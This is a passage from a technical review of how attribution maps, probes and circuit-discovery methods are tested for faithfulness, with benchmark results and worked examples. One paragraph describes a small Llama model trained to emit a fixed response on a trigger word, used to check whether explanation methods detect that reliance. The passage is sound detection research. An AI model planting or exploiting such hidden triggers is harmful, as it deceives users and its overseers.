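- It is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is what its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and wants to know which of two behaviors the model shows as one feature varies within a distance δ of its current value. For example, does the output rise or fall? For any rule that the user might apply to the scores,

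specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with the first behavior, and sensitivity is the lowest among models with the second. A coin flip gives ½ for each, so in the worst case the scores are no better than a coin flip's.

Two models with one feature show why. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0. By completeness, the score must be f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does in between. Model A is x − 1 everywhere, so it outputs 0 at the input and −1 at the baseline, and its score is 1. Model B is 1 − x between 0.9 and 1.1, so it also outputs 0 at the input, but its output falls as x rises through that range. Below 0.9 it follows a straight line down to −1 at the baseline, so its score is also 1. If the user answers "rising" with probability p after seeing a score of 1, the answer is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p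 for model B. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because we can build models that depend only on the feature in question.

The proof requires a baseline that includes values outside the range the user asks about, and a class of models flexible enough to bend outside that range, as ReLU networks can. If the user already knows that the model is linear, the scores reveal its behavior. The plain gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can answer questions about sufficiently small changes. The scores from SHAP and integrated gradients are still true descriptions of the move from the baseline to the input.

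Worst cases could be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether attributions predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients almost always did about as well as guessing. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but the researchers varied single pixels, so this result is weak evidence about how well a map identifies an important region.

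### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, sample values from that range, run the model on each, and report reliance if the output moves by more than a chosen amount. This works if there is a known limit L on how steep the model can be. The chance of detecting a change of size ε with n samples is

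1 − (1 − 2ε/Lδ)ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five samples give a chance of about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. Such testing may be feasible for a watermark covering ten pixels but not for a whole photograph, so attributions may still be useful for deciding what to test.

### Why the criteria disagree

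Tests that measure the model directly can still give opposite results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* constructs a four-feature model that outputs 20 when all features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations on infidelity, computed here for single-feature removals; sufficiency, the drop in output when only the explanation's top two features remain; and comprehensiveness, the drop when those two are removed.

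| Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measurement, and all the measurements are correct. The paper argues that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a list of scores doesn't come with a fixed claim about the model. The scores might mean that the prediction needs the top features, that those features are enough for it, or that the scores predict the size of each change. Which claim to test has to depend on how the explanation will be used. This seems right for the example, but it doesn't justify every disagreement between measurements. If a network fails because gray patches confuse it, an evaluator who wanted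 to know where the evidence lies has measured the wrong thing.

The paper's main case is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while a missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by the full 4, and if the credit use figure was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice. But it would fail for a penalty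 that applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice.

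## Do the methods find features that are known to matter?

Suppose we stamp a small tag on every X-ray that shows a fracture in a training set, and a network learns to rely on the tag. Because we planted the tag, we know a faithful explanation should highlight it, and we can check whether a method does. Several benchmarks work this way. The table lists them roughly from the weakest to the strongest evidence of what the network uses.

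| What the researchers do | Why they think the model uses the signal | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a signal in the training data | The model is accurate | It may use something else, or only part of the signal |
| Also scramble the original labels | No model could be accurate without the signal | It may use only part of the signal |
| Add or remove the signal and rerun the model | The output changes | The result depends on the replacement |
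| Set the network's weights by hand | They know the whole computation | The network may be unlike trained ones |

### When accuracy is the main evidence

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses six geometric shapes on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Its networks name the shape correctly about 99% of the time, and the paper infers that they use the shape and not the background. That is probably true, but the accuracy doesn't show which part of the shape they use. In *AttributionLab* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that a network could recognize a square from its corners. They also trained a network on images with informative objects both in the center and near the edge. It reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the central objects, so a map that highlighted all the objects would have been wrong about which ones the network used.

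*AGOP-IxG* (2026) has the same weakness with tabular data. In its simplest test, the labels depend on five of 20 columns, and the benchmark calculates each column's importance from the formula that generated the labels. It then scores explanations of a trained network using only the rows the network classified correctly, but a network can classify a row correctly without following the formula.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They placed every bird in the training photographs against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network then distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned to use the background. They concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. However, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly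 Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it was also accurate when shown only the animals. A map that also highlights the dog may therefore be correct.

The 2020 study compared maps from 15 methods with two target maps. The first target gives the whole background equal weight and the animal none. The second multiplies the first by the method's own map of the background without the animal. All the methods had SSIM scores between 0.78 and 0.98 on the second target, and the researchers concluded that the methods can reveal this kind of artifact. But the second target is made partly from the method's own output, so a high score partly reflects how consistent the method's maps are with each other. VarGrad had the highest score on the second target, 0.98, and the second lowest on the first, 0.075.

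Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 2 for the model that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a normal model. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most testers noticed that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. They rejected other faulty models more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

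### Making the labels depend on a watermark

Zhou and colleagues make sure the original features can't explain a model's accuracy. They take photographs of two bird species, keep each photograph's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the bird carries no information about the new label. They then alter only the photographs whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark. A model that doesn't use the alteration is right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time on average, which is half when r = 0.5. A model that gets 95% of 200 test photographs right is therefore almost certainly using the alteration.

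The model may also use the alteration's absence, by calling a photograph negative because it has no watermark. The benchmark's relevant region therefore includes every place where an alteration could appear, even in unaltered photographs. A map's score is the share of its total absolute attribution that falls in this region. Zhou and colleagues expect a score close to 100% for a nearly perfect model, while a random map's score would equal the region's share of the image.

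Researchers trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration: blurring around the edges, a darkened center, a stripe of shifted colors, a stripe of noise, and a watermark. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Of the five methods tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP), none consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the altered regions. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image. The maps often showed a watermark's presence better than its absence. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, which people are more likely to miss.

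When r is above 0.5, the bird becomes informative again, and a perfect model can use both the bird and the alteration. Zhou and colleagues treat accuracy as the payoff to be shared and calculate that the altered region's Shapley share should be at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r is 0.8. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations. The mismatch isn't necessarily an error, since SHAP divides up the model's output for one image, not its accuracy.

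A correct pixel map may also put much less than 100% of its attribution on the watermark. Suppose w is 1 when the watermark is present and 0 otherwise, and the model computes 10w − 5 plus 0.01 times each of 5,000 independent noise pixels with a standard deviation of 1. Together the noise pixels typically move the output by about 0.7, far too little to overcome a margin of 5, so the model is almost never wrong. But the slopes add up to 10 for the watermark and 50 for the noise pixels, so a correct gradient map puts only 17% of its attribution on the watermark. High accuracy shows that the predicted label depends on the watermark, but other pixels can still have small effects on the output. A fairer test would compare the effect of changing the whole watermark with that of changing all the noise pixels.

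Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They assigned random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles. People sometimes explain a network's output by its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the review. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review were informative. One trained network put nearly all its attention on them, but over 11 training runs their average share was 16%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

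They also tested models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. When all the articles were informative, nearly all these models selected them almost perfectly. When half of each review contained uninformative articles, one type of model selected some of those and missed some informative ones.

### A hospital tag that the model does or does not use

Researchers can also verify that a model relies on a signal by adding the signal to the trained model's inputs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the training data, one class carried a signal, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers then added the signal to images that lacked it and had been assigned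 to other classes by the network. They counted a network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class associated with that signal. They counted a network as normal only if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class they tested.

They compared each method's maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. In each cell of the table, the first number is the similarity for a network that relies on the tag, and the second is the similarity for a normal network given images with the same tag.

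| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first numbers look encouraging on their own, but many of the second are nearly as high. For dogs, gradient maps resembled the ideal map more when the network did not rely on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. All four methods did worse on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

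In a study with 200 participants, some were warned about possible spurious signals. Participants used a ranking of influential training images, SmoothGrad, or TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a user-defined concept. Only the warned participants who used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2 out of 5.

These methods work best when someone already suspects a particular visible signal, such as a tag. People need them least in that case, because they can add the tag to some images and count how many predictions change.

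### Gradients that highlight an uninformative block

For *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) created BlockMNIST, a collection of images, each with two blocks, one above the other. One block, equally likely to be the top or the bottom, contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square pattern unrelated to the label. Their networks were 99.99% accurate, and blacking out the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged.

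Even so, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of both blocks feature leakage, because the gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they trained ordinary networks on images with the digit always at the top, the gradients no longer highlighted the pattern.

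They prove that this can happen in a simplified dataset. Each input has d blocks, and one of the first d/2 contains a signal whose sign gives the label. The other blocks contain only weak noise. They show that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large in all of the first d/2 blocks and zero in the rest. The gradient separates blocks that can contain the signal from blocks that never do, but it doesn't show which block contains the signal in a given input.

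Whether this makes the gradient unfaithful depends on whether we want to know how changing a feature would affect the output or how much the feature contributed to it. Suppose a model computes x₁ + x₂, and only one of the two features is ever nonzero. At (1, 0) the gradient is (1, 1), which is correct because raising x₂ would raise the output just as much as raising x₁. But x₂ contributed nothing to the output of 1, and gradient times input reflects this by giving (1, 0). Similarly, drawing part of a digit over the square pattern might change a BlockMNIST network's output even though erasing the pattern does not. The gradient may therefore be right to highlight the pattern, but this doesn't show that the pattern led to the prediction.

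### Measuring each part's effect

In the benchmark from *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) remove part of an input, such as a cartoon bird's wings, and use the change in the trained model's output as that part's true importance for that input. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images are familiar to the model. The benchmark uses silhouettes of birds, time series traced from their outlines, and a table with three columns. For the table, "removing" a feature means lowering it by one of 100 small steps.

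The score is the overlap between the measured and the estimated shares of importance, Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ), where 1 is a perfect match. These are some of the results:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP (estimates SHAP by sampling) | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
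| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

None of the nine methods in the study did well on all three kinds of data. The differences on silhouettes mean little, because the gradient's score had a standard deviation of 0.43 across images. On a second measure, which checks whether relevant pixels rank above randomly chosen ones, LIME was far ahead at 0.93, while the gradient scored 0.50, the level of chance. LIME assigns scores to whole segments of an image, which helps it separate the bird from the background, but its low overlap shows that it didn't divide importance correctly among the bird's parts.

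The gradient's near-perfect result in the table is unsurprising, since the gradient measures almost exactly the effect of a very small step. The other methods compared each feature with zero. For 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3), small equal steps give the two features shares of 2/3 and 1/3, while integrated gradients from zero gives 2/5 and 3/5. The overlap is 0.73, although both answers are correct for the comparison they make. A low score on this part of the benchmark can therefore mean that a method measures something other than the effect of a small step.

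### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues avoid guessing what a network has learned by not training it. They set the weights of a 17-layer network so that it counts the pixels of certain colors and reports which color is the most common. It recognizes a color from three whole numbers, one each for red, green and blue. To detect the number N, it combines units of the form

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)),

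which equal 1 if the whole number x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The difference I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x) is then 1 only when x is N. Every pixel of a listed color counts equally, so the correct map is known exactly.

Zhang and colleagues score maps by precision, the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, the share of the relevant pixels' importance that the map recovers. A method passes if F₁, the harmonic mean of the two, is at least 0.5.

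- DeepSHAP, which combines ideas from SHAP and DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effects wrong. It passed only when the researchers ignored signs.
- LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into segments.
- Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the images' actual background color, a very dark gray, and failed with black.
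- Grad-CAM passed when the researchers counted only pixels that raised the output, although its maps were blurry.

They also built a version that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colors, as a trained network might. With this version, the methods' ranking by insertion scores was almost unrelated to their true ranking (a correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.42 without the unpredictable reactions).

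In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each test one kind of behavior. In one, a feature can cancel another, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In another, one feature changes the weight of a second. A third treats zero as a meaningful value, such as a heart rate of zero. The table gives each method's squared error, except in the last column, which gives its maximum sensitivity to small input changes on a separate network for which the benchmark has no correct scores. Lower numbers are better in every column.

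| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zero | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 1.896 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.896 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.825 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 2.089 |
| LIME, linear version | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 1.972 |

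All five methods handle a weighted sum, but none is best on every test. Gradient times input fails when an input of zero is meaningful, because it always gives that input a score of zero. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a network where it should have had none, and the researchers traced this to a popular software library that applied a normalization step in the wrong place.

Even when the weights are known, there is more than one way to divide credit between features. Lee and colleagues derive the correct scores by setting inputs to a baseline value. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, which suggests scores of (1, 1), but the Shapley values are (½, ½). Some of the errors in the table may reflect such differences in definition.

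XAI-Units also includes a small Llama language model trained to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains a trigger word. In the version that responds more reliably, removing one word at a time put all the importance on the trigger. This perfect score is expected, because removing the trigger is also the intervention that defines the right answer. Sampled Shapley values put 67% of the importance on the trigger, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. In a version that responds less reliably, no method put more than 8% on the trigger, but that model's reliance on the trigger is also less clear.

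### Did methods that passed the earlier tests do better?

None of these studies directly measures whether methods that pass invariance or randomization tests are better at finding known features. Several report enough data for a rough comparison, which shows no clear advantage for methods that pass.

In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, randomizing the upper layers of an ImageNet network hardly changed the explanations from five methods, including Guided Backpropagation and PatternAttribution. On the sky and bamboo backgrounds, these five scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on the second target, with a median of 0.83, compared with a median of 0.85 for the other ten methods. The methods that failed the randomization test scored about the same as the others, though the two tests used different networks and the second target is a doubtful standard.

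In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient. On the three sets of images, its similarity to the ideal map was higher by 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07 when the network relied on the tag than when it did not. For the gradient, which had passed the original randomization tests, the differences were 0.09, 0.09 and −0.05. A tag has sharp edges, so a method that behaves partly like an edge detector will tend to highlight it whatever the network uses. That could explain why Guided Backpropagation scored high for both kinds of network, but not why its scores differed more between them than the gradient's did. Noisy maps also score lower on the similarity measure, which probably reduced the gradient's scores.

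BlockMNIST provides another case, since the gradient passes the constant-shift and randomization tests and still highlights the uninformative block.

The evidence on stability is mixed. In XAI-Units, sampled Shapley values were the most stable and had fairly small errors on every test. But integrated gradients and gradient times input were as stable as each other, and only one of them could handle a meaningful zero. A proper study would run both kinds of test on the same networks, with enough methods to calculate a correlation.

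### Do these results carry over to ordinary models?

Zhang and colleagues point out that one failure in an artificial case refutes the claim that a method works for every network of that type. But it doesn't show how often the method fails in practice, and hand-built networks can be unusual. In their color detector, the response to a number peaks at the target value, with a slope of 1 just below it and −1 just above, so the gradient has no single value at the inputs that matter most. Inputs to trained networks rarely fall exactly where the slope changes abruptly like this.

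For XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data, so the results can be compared directly with those from the hand-built networks. For cancellation, the error of integrated gradients was 0.175 on the hand-built networks and 0.060 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients drop to zero. For interactions, the error rose from 0.000 on the hand-built networks to 0.084 on the trained ones, but some of that increase may be because the trained networks had not learned the formula exactly.

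Successes with planted signals may not carry over to ordinary classifiers either. Planted signals are usually strong and confined to one place, whereas an ordinary classifier may combine many weak, overlapping cues, such as texture and color. Even within the hospital-tag experiments, success with a visible tag did not extend to a blurred background. XAI-Units reports a more encouraging result for convolutional networks that learned to recognize shapes on textured backgrounds. About 95% of the attribution fell on the shape when the background was uninformative, but only about half did when the background helped predict the label. The maps therefore responded to a change in which features were useful for prediction.

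Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it on a real model, by training a similar model that must rely on a known feature and checking that the method finds it. Given the false alarms with hospital tags, it also seems useful to train a model that ignores the feature. If the method highlights the tag in both models, then a highlighted tag in the real model is only weak evidence that the model uses it.

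## Do explanations of a model's internal parts survive resampling?

Researchers also explain models, particularly language models, by what happens between the input and the output. They mainly use three tools.

- A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that learns to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal state. Its accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.
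- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Researchers try to name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most.
- Circuit discovery treats the network as a graph and looks for the few components and connections (edges) that carry out a behavior.

Circuit discovery usually relies on activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a prompt x and on an altered prompt x′ that calls for a different answer, copies the state of one edge from the second run into the first, and records how the output changes. If Y(x, m) is the output on x with the edge set to m, and m(x) is the edge's normal state on x, the edge's score is

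S = Y(x, m(x′)) − Y(x, m(x)).

The score correctly measures the effect of an intervention on one pair of prompts. To find a circuit, the researcher averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges, so the circuit can depend on which prompts they used.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests hypotheses about what a model's parts do. Its premise is that any such hypothesis implies that some internal states can be swapped between inputs without affecting the model's behavior. One of the models it studied classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A simplified hypothesis about this model is that component A records only whether there are equally many opening and closing parentheses, component B records only whether a closing parenthesis ever comes too early, and nothing else affects the model's output.

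1. Take a test string, such as `(())`.
2. For A, draw a string that matches it in what A supposedly records. This could be `))((`, which also has equal numbers.
3. For B, draw a string with no early closing parenthesis, such as `((((`.
4. For every other component, draw any string at random.
5. Run the network with each component's state replaced by its state on the string drawn for it.
6. Repeat this for many test strings and measure how much of the original performance is left.

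Neither `))((` nor `((((` is balanced, but if the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "balanced". A common summary is the share of the loss recovered,

(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original),

where the loss L measures the model's errors and L_shuffled is the loss after assigning the model's outputs to the wrong inputs at random. If the original loss is 0.1, the shuffled loss 0.7 and the loss after the swaps 0.25, the hypothesis recovers 75%.

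In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues aim to evaluate hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. A low score shows that some state carried information that the hypothesis left out. A high score is harder to interpret, because the test only checks claims that something doesn't matter. If we add to the hypothesis that A also records the first character, we swap A's state only between strings that share their first character. This makes the test easier to pass, even if the addition is false. The hypothesis that every component records the whole input allows no swaps, so it scores 100%.

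An average can also hide a model's reliance on a feature. Suppose component C responds to the day of the week in a prompt, which is unrelated to the right answer, and sometimes causes the model to make a mistake. Swapping C's state between prompts moves the mistakes to other prompts, but their expected number stays the same. The hypothesis that C is irrelevant therefore passes, even though the model relies on the day of the week. Comparing the output on each prompt before and after the swap would reveal that reliance.

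Published circuits can contain unnecessary parts too. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether six circuits from earlier research preserve the model's behavior, confine it to a small part of the model, and contain nothing unnecessary. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

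### Finding the circuit again with resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a paper first released in 2025, repeated circuit discovery with different data. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks:

- In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences such as "Jessica and Rachel went to the garden. Rachel gave a drink to".
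- In subject-verb agreement, it chooses a singular or plural verb.
- In greater-than, it completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

Patching every edge separately is slow, so the researchers mostly used EAP-IG, which estimates every edge's score from gradients averaged over steps between the two prompts. For the bootstrap test, they sampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, each of which repeated some prompts and typically left out about a third.

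They compared the resulting circuits with two measures. The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either one, so it is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

On average, bootstrapped circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.561 and a circuit error of 0.440, compared with 0.799 and 0.150 for circuits found from paraphrased prompts. The paraphrase averages leave out the subject-verb agreement task. On the model-task combinations that both tests cover, the Jaccard index is about 0.43 for bootstrapping and 0.80 for paraphrasing, and the circuit error is about 0.38 for bootstrapping and 0.15 for paraphrasing.

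These are the bootstrap results by task:

| Task | Model | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 |
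| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8, and only one row of the table meets that standard. Stability can also be a poor guide to faithfulness. On Llama-3.2-1B, the agreement circuits overlapped with one another more than the greater-than circuits did, but their outputs differed from the model's nearly four times as often.

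The researchers take the high circuit errors as evidence that resampling makes circuits less faithful. I doubt it, because their circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama had almost the same errors when the data were held fixed (about 0.20 for greater-than, 0.69 for IOI and 0.75 for agreement). On IOI, the same model had an error of only 0.18 in the paraphrase test. Something other than resampling must also explain this lower error, perhaps the prompts the test started from.

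The low overlap is real, but the Jaccard index makes it look worse for small circuits. With the data fixed, the IOI circuits for this model had between 3 and 12 edges. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have a Jaccard index of only 5/9, or 0.56. Larger samples should help with near-ties at the cutoff. When the researchers patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would give a standard error of about 5% of the mean, but two edges with nearly equal scores could still swap ranks.

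Changing the method had an even larger effect. For the greater-than task on the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges. The circuits shared only three edges but had similar errors, 0.20 and 0.19. The results were more consistent about which edges to exclude. Across 330 circuits found for greater-than in GPT-2 small with varying settings, only 464 of 32,491 edges appeared at all, though just seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

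### When a circuit should change

A faithful circuit should differ between prompts if the model processes them differently. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, therefore separate three kinds of variance: how the circuit changes with new prompts from the same source, how it changes when the prompts are reworded, and how well a single circuit works across different prompts.

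They trace part of the first kind to a flaw in EAP-IG. Suppose a model outputs a² + 0.8b, where a = x² and b = x, and the input x rises from 0 to 1. Holding a at its starting value lowers the final output by 1, while holding b lowers it by 0.8, so a should rank first. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a by the average slope along the way. This gives ∫₀¹ 2x² dx = ⅔, which is less than 0.8, so EAP-IG ranks b first. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the change in a during that step and gets the correct effect, ∫₀¹ 2a da = 1. They prove that CEAP always gets the order right when the output is a sum of separate branches like these, though not for networks in general.

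The comparison covered four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, using four samples of 1,000 prompts per task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, while reproducing the model's behavior about equally well. So some of the instability came from the scoring method.

Rewording a prompt, however, can change the circuit found. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates for IOI and greater-than prompts, and in a second model. A circuit averaged over several templates may then describe none of them well, much as an average over retrained models may not describe the one in use.

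These results seem to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. But their test left out agreement, and it compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models use redundant algorithms for what people regard as one task, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the possible templates are endless. The first conclusion seems too strong for subject-verb agreement. In "The author from the cities", the model has to carry information about "author" forward to the last word before it can choose a verb. In "The authors that the guard", the next verb's subject is "guard", the last word, so the information is already there. Even an efficient network would therefore need different edges for these two prompts.

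The practical warning still holds. In one case, the researchers patched a circuit found on one prompt into another to encourage a plural verb, but the model favored a singular one. They also tried models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping these would use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so this isn't good evidence that the templates had come to share an algorithm.

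They consider the third kind of variance largely harmless. Their unfaithfulness score is |1 − Q_circuit/Q_model|, where Q is the change in the output measure between the original prompt and the altered one. The score becomes very large when the model's output barely changes. If Q is 0.01 for the model and 0.21 for the circuit, the score is 20. If Q is 0.8 for the model and 0.6 for the circuit, the score is 0.25, although the gap is 0.2 in both cases. In their data, the worst scores tended to come from prompts with a small Q_model.

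### A guarantee against changes in the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee of stability. They start with a set of examples, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles. In each of 1,000 runs, they delete each example with probability p and apply a circuit discovery method to the rest. A component goes into the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, with allowance for sampling error, and stays out if it is missing from more than τ of them. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out.

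An edit to the data can affect a run only if the edited example escapes deletion. With r edits, the share of runs that include a component can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, so the guarantee covers up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

edits. For photographs, the researchers mainly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, meaning that someone can add, remove or replace one photograph. For language tasks, r ranged from 8 to 59. The highest value required deleting 99% of the prompts. With 100 prompts, that leaves one per run on average, and about 37% of runs would have none unless the procedure rules this out.

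The theorem states that certified components stay in the circuit, but the proof shows only that they keep their majority. With the settings for photographs, one edit could lower a component's share from 0.96 to 0.56. That is still a majority but is below τ, so the method would abstain and drop the component.

The guarantee also doesn't establish whether the network relies on the certified components. The circuit equivalent of the uniform gray square is a discovery method that ignores the examples and always returns the same arbitrary circuit. Every component of that circuit would be certified.

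Anani and colleagues test their circuits separately by switching off the rest of the network. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, certified circuits in a ResNet-101 named the right class 95% of the time, against 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, certified circuits were right 94% of the time, uncertified circuits 60%, and the full network 7%. They interpret this as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept better. But a circuit that explains the network should match the network's accuracy, which means being right only about 7% of the time on ImageNet-A.

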